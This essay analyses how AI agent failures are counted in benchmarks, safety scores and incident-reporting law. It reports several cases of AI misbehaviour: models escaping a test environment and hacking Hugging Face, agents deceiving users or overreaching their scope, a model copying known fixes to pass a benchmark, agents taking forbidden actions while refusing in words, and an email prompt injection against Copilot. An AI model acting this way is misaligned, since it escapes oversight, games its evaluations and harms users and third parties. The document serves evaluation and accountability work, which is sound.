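| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |

In a rear-end crash between two cars, one strikes and the other is struck, so a driver who never struck anyone but was struck at the average rate would be in half as many of these crashes as the average driver. Waymo's reduction is 48% (95% interval roughly 36% to 58%), about what one would expect if its cars almost never hit anyone from behind and other drivers hit them at the normal rate. A different mix of striking and being struck could produce the same total, but researchers can check this against the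 individual crash reports, whose identifiers Waymo publishes.

The breakdown is also relevant to the worry that robotaxis brake for shadows and get hit from behind. Waymo's cars were in 88 rear-end injury crashes. If they stopped so abruptly that other drivers hit them twice as often as average, we would expect about 169, even if the cars never struck anyone themselves.

Waymo would look much worse if judged only by its mix of crash types. Rear-end crashes make up 48% of its injury crashes, compared with 17% of the human baseline, although Waymo has far fewer of them per mile. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across every company that files reports, so it doesn't need mileage data. The paper acknowledges that this method can't measure crash rates.

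An operator of AI agents could use the same approach for failures that begin outside its product. If a cloud outage causes an agent to lose files, the operator can count the incident and compare the agent's failure rate with that of engineers doing similar work on the same cloud, counting their outage failures too. The outage then affects both rates, and the agent still gets credit if it copes better than the engineers do. A bug in the agent's own scaffold would raise only the agent's rate, as it should.

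Police have recorded car crashes for generations, but companies seldom publish how often their engineers delete a live database. Without such figures for human engineers, nobody outside Amazon can check how its coding agents compare with its engineers.

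## AI agent benchmarks: discarding and rerunning failed runs

Benchmarks make agents easier to compare because they give every agent the same tasks and scoring. Testers can also rerun a failed task, which Waymo and Amazon cannot do with a crash or an outage. Rerunning is often justified, since many runs fail for reasons unrelated to the model. But choosing which runs to repeat can change the score.

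### When the test breaks

In a typical run, a computer sets up a container, an isolated environment where the agent can work without damaging anything else. The scaffold runs the model until it finishes the task or runs out of time. A grader, usually another program, then decides whether the agent succeeded.

Any of these parts can fail. The container may crash, or the time limit may expire while the agent waits for an overloaded server. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI broke several scaffolds by removing a setting from the interface to two of its models. Graders can also have bugs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a scoring bug in one benchmark that understated the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Some tasks are impossible. In τ-bench Airline, where agents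 serve simulated airline customers, one task depends on a cabin-upgrade tool that changes the price but not the cabin.

The case for excluding failures like these is stronger than the case for excluding any incident in real use. Nobody lost a file, so excluding them hides no harm. Customers will never use the benchmark's grader, so its mistakes don't help predict what the agent will do for them. If one company happens to run its tests when the servers are slow, counting the timeouts would rank its agent below an equally good rival.

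Testers can also repair a broken container and run the task again to measure how the agent does without the fault, whereas a drug company has to rely on assumptions to estimate how its patients would have done without a lockdown.

It isn't always clear, though, whether the test or the agent caused a failure. If a container runs out of memory, the limit may have been too low, or the agent may have loaded a huge file it didn't need. In 2026 Anthropic measured the effect of such limits by running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, with six different allowances of computing resources. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-percentage-point gap in scores between the tightest and most generous allowances, which is often larger than the gap between the top agents on a leaderboard.

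Raising the memory limit to three times each task's stated requirements cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score rose by too little to distinguish from chance. Higher limits than that helped agents solve problems they could not solve before, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). So extra memory mostly repairs the test up to that level, then makes it easier. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to reset the limits in version 4.0. Most of the remaining errors are model refusals and answers that exceed the length limit, which would be hard to blame on the infrastructure.

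### Capability tests and safety tests

In 2024 METR published guidance on testing whether a model could carry out dangerous tasks on its own. METR distinguished "real" failures, which have no obvious fix, from "spurious" ones, which a bug fix, a small amount of training or a better scaffold would remove. It counted any failure caused by a bug as spurious, whether the bug was in the agent, the task or the infrastructure. One of its examples was scaffold code that cut off the end of the task instructions. When a spurious failure appeared in the final test, testers could repair the fault and rerun the task, patch the failure and let the run continue, or count the run as a success.

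Counting a crash as a success makes sense given METR's purpose, which was to find out what somebody could get the model to do with moderate extra effort. Thieves might retrain a stolen model, or a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the test. The worse mistake would be to call a dangerous model harmless, so METR told testers not to use their discretion to lower the score, and it set a stricter standard for dismissing a success as spurious than for dismissing a failure. METR described its recommendations as reasoned guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

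This method can overestimate a model's score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, counting every infrastructure error as a success would have added 5.8 points to the score under the tightest limits, but preventing almost two-thirds of those errors made no clear difference. The overestimate is tolerable when the goal is to estimate the most a model might be able to do.

In a safety test, forgiving failures has the opposite effect. Suppose an agent attempts 200 dangerous tasks, completes 60 and crashes in 20. In a separate test of 200 ordinary tasks, it breaks a rule in 6 and crashes in 20.

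| Treatment of the 20 crashed runs | Dangerous tasks completed | Ordinary tasks with a broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing bad would have happened | 60 of 200 (30%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Discard them | 60 of 180 (33%) | 6 of 180 (3.3%) |
| Assume the worst | 80 of 200 (40%) | 26 of 200 (13%) |

METR's most forgiving option makes an agent look more dangerous in a capability test, because the bad outcome in that test is completing a dangerous task. Forgiving failures in a safety test makes the agent look safer. Operators may describe both choices in the same words ("we did not penalise the agent for infrastructure problems").

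METR counted a model's ethical refusal to do a task as a spurious failure, because a little retraining would probably remove it. But if the task is to write malware, the same refusal should count as good behaviour in a safety record.

### Dropped runs and lucky reruns

Readers of a benchmark score can seldom tell how testers treated failed runs. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, examined the code of 50 popular tools for testing and training agents and found that none reports the number of failed, errored or skipped runs next to the main score. They sorted the tools into 51 entries because one tool handles failures in two ways. In 31 entries, the code drops failures without any visible count. In 11, it absorbs them into the score; one training library, for example, gives a run zero if the scoring code crashes. In the other 9, it records failures somewhere else.

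The way a benchmark counts missing answers can change the gap between two agents, even when the runs stay the same. Two coding agents, SWE-agent and Agentless, used the same OpenAI model on 500 programming tasks. SWE-agent submitted no answer for 50 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 percentage points if missing answers count as failures and by 13.3 if they are left out. Neither figure is obviously right, because a missing answer should count as a failure if the agent got off track and never finished, but not if its container crashed.

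Masters and colleagues also collected 37 cases in which different rules gave different results for success, cost or time. They looked for discrepancies, so these cases aren't typical of all benchmarks. On two simpler tests, where a model writes one short program or answers a multiple-choice question, changing the rule moved the score by a point or less. On τ-bench, a different grading method moved scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the order of two leading models.

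Reruns can also inflate an agent's score, because agents don't do the same thing every time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a set of programming tasks for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They found that a score based on one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time, and testers mistake a tenth of its genuine failures for infrastructure problems and rerun them. If 60% of those reruns succeed, the agent's score rises to 62.4%.

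Rerunning has a proportionally much larger effect on a safety score. If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of runs, and testers rerun half of those runs because the logs look odd, 99% of the reruns will be clean even if the oddity was irrelevant. The measured rate will fall to about 0.5%. A clean rerun is therefore almost no evidence that a bug caused the original violation. To show that, testers would need to run the task many times with the bug and many times without it. If the agent broke the rule in 20 of 100 runs with the bug and 1 of 100 without it, that would be convincing evidence that the bug was the cause.

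### Checking only the failures

Testers mostly look for faults in a benchmark when an agent fails, just as engineers do with scaffold bugs, so they mostly correct mistakes that counted against the agent.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 800 of 1,000 tasks, and the grader misjudges 5% of the successes and 5% of the failures. It marks 40 successes as failures and 10 failures as successes, for a score of 77%. If testers review only the runs marked as failures, they correct the 40 errors but miss the other 10, and the score rises to 81%. Reviewing every run would give the true rate of 80%. Reviewing only the failures makes the score more accurate here, but turns an underestimate into an overestimate.

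Kirgis and colleagues reviewed τ-bench Airline by reading the logs of 13 models and concluded that 25 of its 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had expected answers that broke the airline's own policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. They measured success as the share of tasks that an agent would complete in all of five attempts. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%.

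If half the tasks average 40.0% and all the tasks average 20.8%, the removed half must average 1.6%. The doubling comes almost entirely from dropping tasks that the agents practically never completed five times in a row. Impossible tasks would produce that pattern, but it is also partly a result of how the reviewers searched. They started with tasks in which fewer than 5% of runs succeeded, or which stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Their AI reviewers had instructions to stop at once if a run was not marked as a failure, so a task with a grader that accepted wrong answers would probably have stayed in.

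There are good reasons to trust most of the exclusions anyway. The researchers checked each excluded task by hand and removed it for all 13 models, including any that had passed it, so they didn't favour one agent. A separate team at Amazon had flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which the researchers also removed. Results are still awkward to compare, because Kirgis and colleagues kept 25 tasks, Rabanser and colleagues kept the 26 that the Amazon team had approved, and only 21 tasks are in both sets.

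The same issue arises in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), an October 2026 physics test that gave agents 50 unpublished calculations, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. Several answers first marked wrong were correct, because the model had found errors in the human solutions. After the final runs, the researchers also found that two questions didn't fully specify which conventions to use, and they accepted the ones the agents had chosen.

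Correcting the answer key was clearly right, but it is unclear whether anyone checked the answers marked correct as closely. Several human solutions contained errors that came to light because an agent disagreed with them, so others might contain errors that an agent shared. The risk is small here because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess, so an agent would have to make the same mistake as the human expert to get undeserved credit. This could happen if both relied on a flawed formula in a published paper, and many of the problems are adapted from published work. Undeserved credit would be much more likely in a test with yes-or-no answers.

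OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a more balanced review. OpenAI checked SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 public programming tasks, both for tests so strict that they rejected good solutions and for tests so weak that they accepted incomplete ones. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, while a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. The two reviews disagreed most about weak tests, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the other review.

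The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, as OpenAI estimates, the model passed broken tasks making up at least a tenth of the benchmark, and a review of its failures would have missed them.

Cursor, which makes a coding agent, audited successes on the same benchmark. It found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the known fix, instead of working it out, in 63% of the tasks it solved. Discarding those successes would have cut the model's score from 87.1% to about 32%. Cursor instead blocked access to the old fixes and reran the test. The model scored 73.0%, so it could evidently solve many of those tasks without copying. Cursor's own model fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, which makes it harder to dismiss the audit as an attack on a competitor.

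### How often and how badly agents break rules

A pass can also hide unsafe behaviour. An agent that books the right flight with the wrong credit card may satisfy a grader that looks only at the booking. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score safety separately from success, using an AI judge that reads the whole log. Their compliance score is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. Their harm score covers only the tasks with a violation. It gives each a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on how serious the worst violation was, and subtracts the average weight from 1. They combine the two as

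safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score).

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10 of 100 tasks, eight times mildly and twice severely. Its compliance is 0.90. The average severity weight of its violations is 0.4, so its harm score is 0.60 and its safety score is 0.96. If the company that made it blames a bug for six of the mild violations and counts those tasks as clean, compliance rises to 0.96 and safety to 0.975. But the harm score falls to 0.375, because half of the remaining violations are severe. If the company published only compliance or only safety, its agent would appear to have improved, while the harm score would draw attention to the two severe violations.

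The combined score can look reassuring even when an agent occasionally does something terrible, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability average. Among the 15 models they tested, the most recent broke rules much less often than older ones. Most violations were mild or moderate, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds. Nearly every agent scored better on safety after the researchers removed the faulty airline tasks. Some of the apparent misconduct may therefore have been caused by faulty tasks, which is a good argument for excluding them from safety scores too.

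Other results show how much a final score can leave out. In 13 of the airline tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound, the simulated customer keeps pressing for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar success rates, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Masters and colleagues reanalysed a benchmark that checks whether agents refuse harmful requests. The benchmark had classified 4,855 written answers as safe, but 1,002 of them (20.6%) came with a forbidden action, such as calling a tool the agent should not have used. In 997 of those cases, the agent refused the request in words but took the forbidden action anyway. A tester who checked only the answers classified as unsafe would have missed these cases.

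### Testing an excuse with a repeat measurement

Companies also blame the test when outsiders criticise their products. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of how seven chatbots and AI search tools answered voters' questions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the study covered 151,872 answers about 63 races. The study examined answers rather than actions, but the dispute that followed could also arise over an agent.

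In October, 13.9% of the answers about how and when to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) gives rates for three of the chatbots of one answer in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

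Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, through which programmers connect their own software to the model. The testers said they had got comparable results on the web interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because a company can add instructions to its website, such as a reminder to check official sources, that programmers using the developer interface don't get. If the explanation is correct, Claude should make far fewer errors on the web, where the safeguards are active, and anyone can check whether it does. Without that check, accepting the explanation and dropping Claude from the results would mean deciding without evidence, as would rejecting it as a typical corporate excuse. Dropping Claude would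 lower the overall error rate from 13.9% to about 10.7% if all seven products answered the same number of questions.

If the web results were comparable, the missing safeguards can't explain much of the error rate. Even if Anthropic is right that they were inactive, Claude would have given voters about as many wrong answers with them switched on.

The strength of this evidence depends on how the testers compared the interfaces. If the safeguards halved the error rate, from one in three to one in six, testers would need about 105 answers from each interface to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In a check of 20 answers, the results could easily look "comparable" by chance. Testers should ask both interfaces the same questions, and graders shouldn't know which interface produced which answer. Testers should also collect both sets of answers on the same days, because deadlines pass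 and companies change their products. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, so anyone who repeats the test now will be testing a changed product.

The testers had already published a result, so they had some interest in confirming it. Anthropic could have settled the matter by asking Claude the same questions with every safeguard active and publishing the answers.

If the web version had done much better, the original figure would still have been a fair warning about the apps that other companies build on the developer interface, which voters also use. It would have been wrong only as a description of Anthropic's own website.

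### A defensible rule for reruns

Testers should write down the grounds for discarding a run before they see any results, and base them on the equipment, not the outcome. The grounds should be as specific as "the server lost its network connection for more than 60 seconds", because "the agent failed for a technical reason" leaves too much to judgement. Testers can also run a simple fixed script on the same servers to find out whether agents are causing some of the crashes. If the script crashes in 2% of runs and an agent in 6%, most of the agent's crashes are probably related to what it was doing.

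The rule for discarding runs has to apply to passes as well as failures. If a server loses its connection from 2:00 to 2:20, testers should repeat every run that was in progress on it, including those that recovered and passed. Repeating only the failures would bias the results, just as checking heart patients' eligibility for a trial only after they had died would. Each run should be repeated once, and the second result should stand even if it is worse. Grader faults may not appear in server records, so testers can look for them by reviewing a random sample of passes. If they check 300 and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of passes are wrong.

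Whoever applies the rule should not be able to see the score or the model's name. A program can do most of the work of applying it, using the servers' records. When a case needs human judgement, the agent's developers can explain what happened but not vote, as in independent scoring of weapons tests.

Finally, testers should publish what they discarded. Masters and colleagues propose attaching a "drops manifest" to every score, listing the runs and data it leaves out. Even a bare count of missing tasks lets readers calculate a range for the full score. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in one programming benchmark for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 334 of those 477, or 70%, its score on all 500 would have been between 66.8% and 71.4%. In a project with 21,730 runs, Kapoor and colleagues found from the logs that one scaffold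 had leaked benchmark data to the agents. They excluded all of that scaffold's results, explained why in the paper, and released the logs from the whole project.

When testers discard a run after an equipment failure, they should still count any safety violations the agent committed before the failure, because discarding the run doesn't undo them. For example, if an agent refunds the wrong customer and the container crashes a minute later, testers can fairly repeat the run to find out whether the agent can finish the task, but the wrong refund should still count as a violation.

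## Incident-reporting rules: whether the cause decides what gets reported

Nobody can rerun an accident like a benchmark task to find its cause, so a government that requires accident reports has to decide how much a company must know about the cause before filing one. Most rules require very little. The company reports because somebody got hurt or something broke, and works out why afterwards.

### Three definitions of an AI incident

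The OECD, whose incident monitor also recorded the Amazon and Replit cases, has the broadest of the main definitions. In the wording Ezell and colleagues quote, an AI incident is an event in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to an incident is a "hazard".

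The word "use" in the OECD's definition covers misuse and user error. If a fraudster clones a voice to rob a pensioner, or a nurse misreads a correct warning, the software has worked properly but its use has led to harm. The OECD published the definition in 2024, and it is not binding.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more narrowly. An AI system's "incident or malfunctioning" qualifies only if it causes, directly or indirectly, death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't mention misuse or user error. But it lists incidents as well as malfunctions and includes indirect harm, so it probably covers cases where the system worked as designed but someone used it badly.

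Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must report a serious incident to national authorities as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must normally report no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first.

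Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but on the most natural reading nobody has to comply with it yet, because in July the European Union postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments left Article 73 itself unchanged, but the law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the delayed duties. Systems already on the market when the rules start will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

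Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. That duty has applied since August 2025, and the National Law Review notes that the July amendments didn't delay the rules for such models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones.

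Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and one of the models in the break-in was an unreleased prototype. If the exemption applied, the decision to report would depend on whether the model was already on the market, not on the harm or its cause.

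California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is narrower still. It covers developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of incident:

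- access to a model's weights without permission, or their theft or alteration, if this results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which roughly means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, through routes such as weapons or cyberattacks
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

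The list doesn't mention malfunction or user error. A bug that led to loss of control and an injury would count, and so would misuse that ended in a catastrophe. Replit's deletion of a customer's database would not count, whatever the cause. Deception counts even if nobody gets hurt, but not in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The Hugging Face break-in would be a difficult case. It apparently injured nobody, so the state would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI, and OpenAI might reply that the incident began in an evaluation. That reply would be weak if the evaluation was designed to measure hacking skill rather than deception.

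### Medical devices and aircraft

American rules for medical devices are much older. A manufacturer has 30 days to tell the FDA after receiving information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The regulation defines "caused or contributed" to include failure, malfunction, user error, and bad design, manufacture or labelling.

If a nurse types ten times the intended dose into an infusion pump and the patient dies, the manufacturer has to report the death even though the pump delivered the dose entered. A confusing keypad may have contributed to the mistake, and the manufacturer may be the only one able to notice the same mistake at 20 hospitals. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

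An aircraft's operator must immediately notify the NTSB of an accident, whether the cause was a cracked wing, a drunk pilot or a bird strike. An accident means a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft between the time anyone boards to fly and the time everyone has got off. The NTSB investigates the probable cause after it is notified.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Malfunction, misuse and user error | Status in December 2026 |
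|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition | Harm from an AI system's development, use or malfunction | Covers all three | Not binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | One of four serious harms linked to a high-risk system | Names malfunction, probably covers the others | Formally applies, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | One of four listed events, most involving death or injury | Names none, covers each if it leads to a listed event | In force |
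| US medical-device rule | Possible contribution to death or serious injury, or a dangerous malfunction | Names malfunction and user error | In force |
| US aviation rule | Death, serious injury or substantial damage | Cause makes no difference | In force |

The device rule and Article 73 require a causal link between the harm and the product, but a possible contribution or a reasonable likelihood is enough. The company can report first and then investigate why the product behaved as it did. The US order on self-driving crashes works in much the same way.

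This order of events is partly because causes take time to find. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models had carried out the hack. By then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. If OpenAI had needed to establish whether a bug was responsible before having to report, the authorities would have waited even longer.

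The other reason is that companies take advantage of exemptions. Wei and Heim cite a study of US state laws on data breaches, some of which excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, presumably because a thief can't read it without the key. Companies then failed to report thefts even when the key was stolen too. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. An exemption for harm "caused by a software bug" would be at least as easy to stretch.

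Article 73 also protects the evidence. Before informing the authorities, a provider investigating an incident may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. Engineers who fix a bug immediately might overwrite the old version, and then nobody could run it again to check whether the bug caused the incident.

A report made on these terms shouldn't be treated as an admission of fault, because the company often doesn't yet know what went wrong. Under the device regulation, a manufacturer that files a report doesn't thereby admit that its product caused the harm, and may deny that it did. US law also keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. Without such protection, a careful lawyer would tell the company to finish its investigation first and report only what it had to.

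### Why report counts make poor rates

The FDA warns against using its public database of device reports alone to calculate or compare rates of harm. Some events appear twice, many never appear, and the database doesn't record how often doctors used each device.

Reporting can be close to complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Suppose one company reports 91% of its AI agent's incidents and a rival reports only 30%. If the first agent has 100 incidents in a million tasks and the second has 200, the regulator receives 91 reports about the first and 60 about the second. The second agent appears to have about a third fewer incidents, although it had twice as many.

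Changing which incidents people may report can have a larger effect. Wei and Heim describe a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents had caused no harm. If a hospital with that pattern had been recording only harmful incidents and began to accept reports of harmless ones too, its count would rise more than fivefold even if patient care stayed the same.

The NTSB divides accidents by flight hours to get a rate, but neither Article 73 nor SB 53 requires companies to report how many tasks their systems perform. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. Even complete answers would not include the number of tasks, which is needed to calculate a rate.

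### Two public collections with opposite entry rules

The AI Incident Database accepts reports of alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". Nobody has to prove the allegation or establish the cause, so the database includes the Kiro outage despite Amazon's denial. This rule resembles the legal ones, but the evidence, mostly press reports, is usually weaker.

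METR keeps a catalogue with nearly the opposite rule. It includes an incident only if an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention, and it leaves out evaluations designed to elicit misaligned behaviour. METR scores each of the 44 incidents on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and on deception. In a June progress report, METR (2026) lists breaking out of a sandbox as an example of overreach, and lying to users or erasing evidence as examples of deception. Twenty-five incidents involve some of both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None of the agents managed to disable monitoring or erase the logs.

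This is a good filter for studying intent. If an agent deletes an archive because a scaffold cut off the user's message, that is no evidence that the agent knowingly disobeys people, and a few hundred such cases would make the relevant ones hard to find. It also makes sense to leave out tests built to elicit misbehaviour. Researchers can spend weeks constructing a situation in which cheating is the easiest way out, and their results show how a model behaves under that pressure. Mixing those results with incidents from ordinary work would exaggerate how readily agents misbehave on their own.

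The catalogue would leave out far too much to serve as an overall safety record. It would exclude an agent that wipes a hospital's files because of a scaffold bug, but could include one that cheats on a practice task and harms nobody. A misunderstood refund policy can cost customers as much as a deliberate evasion, but it isn't clearly against anyone's intention. METR's rule also reverses the order in the legal rules, because somebody has to decide what the agent was doing before the incident can count. METR says public accounts often contain too little information to grade an incident easily. If a company publishes only the word "misconfiguration", outsiders have no basis for including the case.

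The sources are also uneven. METR drew 18 incidents from its own capability evaluations, in which it had found more than 100 cheating solutions, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its models, and three from a single OpenAI blog post. The simpler explanation for Anthropic's larger share is that it described more of what it found, though its models may misbehave more often. Ranking companies by their number of entries would penalise the one that published most. METR doesn't rank them, and it warns that companies could have missed or not disclosed much more severe incidents.

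### System, context and cognition

Once somebody has reported an incident, investigators need a way to look for its causes. Ezell and colleagues adapt methods from aviation and other dangerous industries, which treat an accident as the end of a chain. They sort the causes into three groups:

- **System factors** are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next, such as its training data, training methods, system prompt and scaffold.
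- **Contextual factors** are the circumstances of a particular use, including the task, the tools and the information the agent receives.
- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in what the agent does with all this. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a sound choice incorrectly. The term describes observable behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

Cognitive errors come last in the sequence of causes, and the other factors help to produce them. In the case of the deleted archive, the scaffold that shortened the message is a system factor, and the agent's permission to delete the archive is a contextual one. The agent may have made no cognitive error, unless the message broke off so oddly that the agent should have asked about it. "It was a bug" is correct, but it names only one factor, and a company that stopped there might never look at the permissions.

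The framework also shows how little outsiders can establish from public information. In 2025 researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a user's confidential data. An attacker could send the user such an email, and the scaffold failed to filter out its hidden instructions. But Copilot might have mistaken the instructions for the user's own, or recognised them as suspicious and obeyed anyway. Microsoft's public description of the flaw doesn't show which of these faults occurred.

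To distinguish the three groups of causes, investigators need three kinds of record. Activity logs should include the inputs and outputs of every component, because a log of only what the user typed and what the agent did wouldn't show where a message lost its second half. System documentation should include a history of changes to show what was new. The developer also needs a record of each tool's version, errors and state before and after the agent used it. The model's written reasoning can help with all three groups, though it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision.

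Many of these records don't last long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in August 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed with some business customers to keep nothing. If a customer notices after six weeks that an agent has been altering invoices, the logs may already be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where agents handle money or have access to people's accounts, though this would reduce privacy.

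Missing logs don't affect a count based on outcomes, because errors such as wrong invoices can be counted without knowing their cause. A record that excludes bugs needs a rule for incidents that nobody can explain. Those incidents should count, because otherwise an operator could improve the agent's record by keeping poor logs.

Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the line between system and context can blur, and they advise analysts to choose whichever category best helps them find a remedy. That is good advice for repairing an agent, but if the framework were used to exclude one category of failures from the agent's safety record, the record would depend on which of two reasonable labels an analyst chose.

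### Who assigns the cause

After the Hugging Face break-in, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones.

As The Decoder describes the proposal, investigators would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They would then look for the root cause, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it. For this they would need access to the models, full transcripts, staff and training data. They might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that investigators could publish basic facts sooner through narrower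 ones.

The outside investigation of the break-in was much smaller. Redwood Research reports that its chief scientist and two METR employees worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and took no payment. They looked mostly at the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Their scope excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. They could therefore say a good deal about what the agents did, but little about how training had produced the behaviour or whether the fixes would work, which were two of METR's main concerns. Their findings are better evidence for a record of the models' tendencies than for one of the company's conduct.

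An accident investigator with legal powers doesn't have to limit an inquiry to what the company is comfortable with. The EU has moved some way towards creating such an investigator. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office is now the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and will receive serious-incident reports about them. For these systems, the office can order a company to preserve data and give access, inspect its premises and appoint independent experts. These powers would let the office check a company's claim that a bug caused an incident, if it has enough staff to use them.

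The United States relies on voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may have to start before they know which standards to apply. Auditors are not accident investigators, but they could help make safety records more reliable by checking the logs for a random sample of incidents that a company attributes to bugs. The announced commitment doesn't specify such checks, and the companies will choose their own auditors.

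A proposal in Congress would make some disputes about cause less important. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Under that rule, a developer could not avoid liability by showing that it never wanted the behaviour. Hugging Face would seem to qualify as a third party, but a customer whose own agent deleted its database might not, so the rule could fail to cover cases like Replit's.

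Liability would also give companies new reasons to argue about cause. A developer might claim that the user intended the action, or that another company's tool caused it. But liability and safety records can use different rules. A court may need to divide the blame for a deleted database between two companies, but a record of how often agents delete databases can count the event before the court decides.

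### The costs of reporting more

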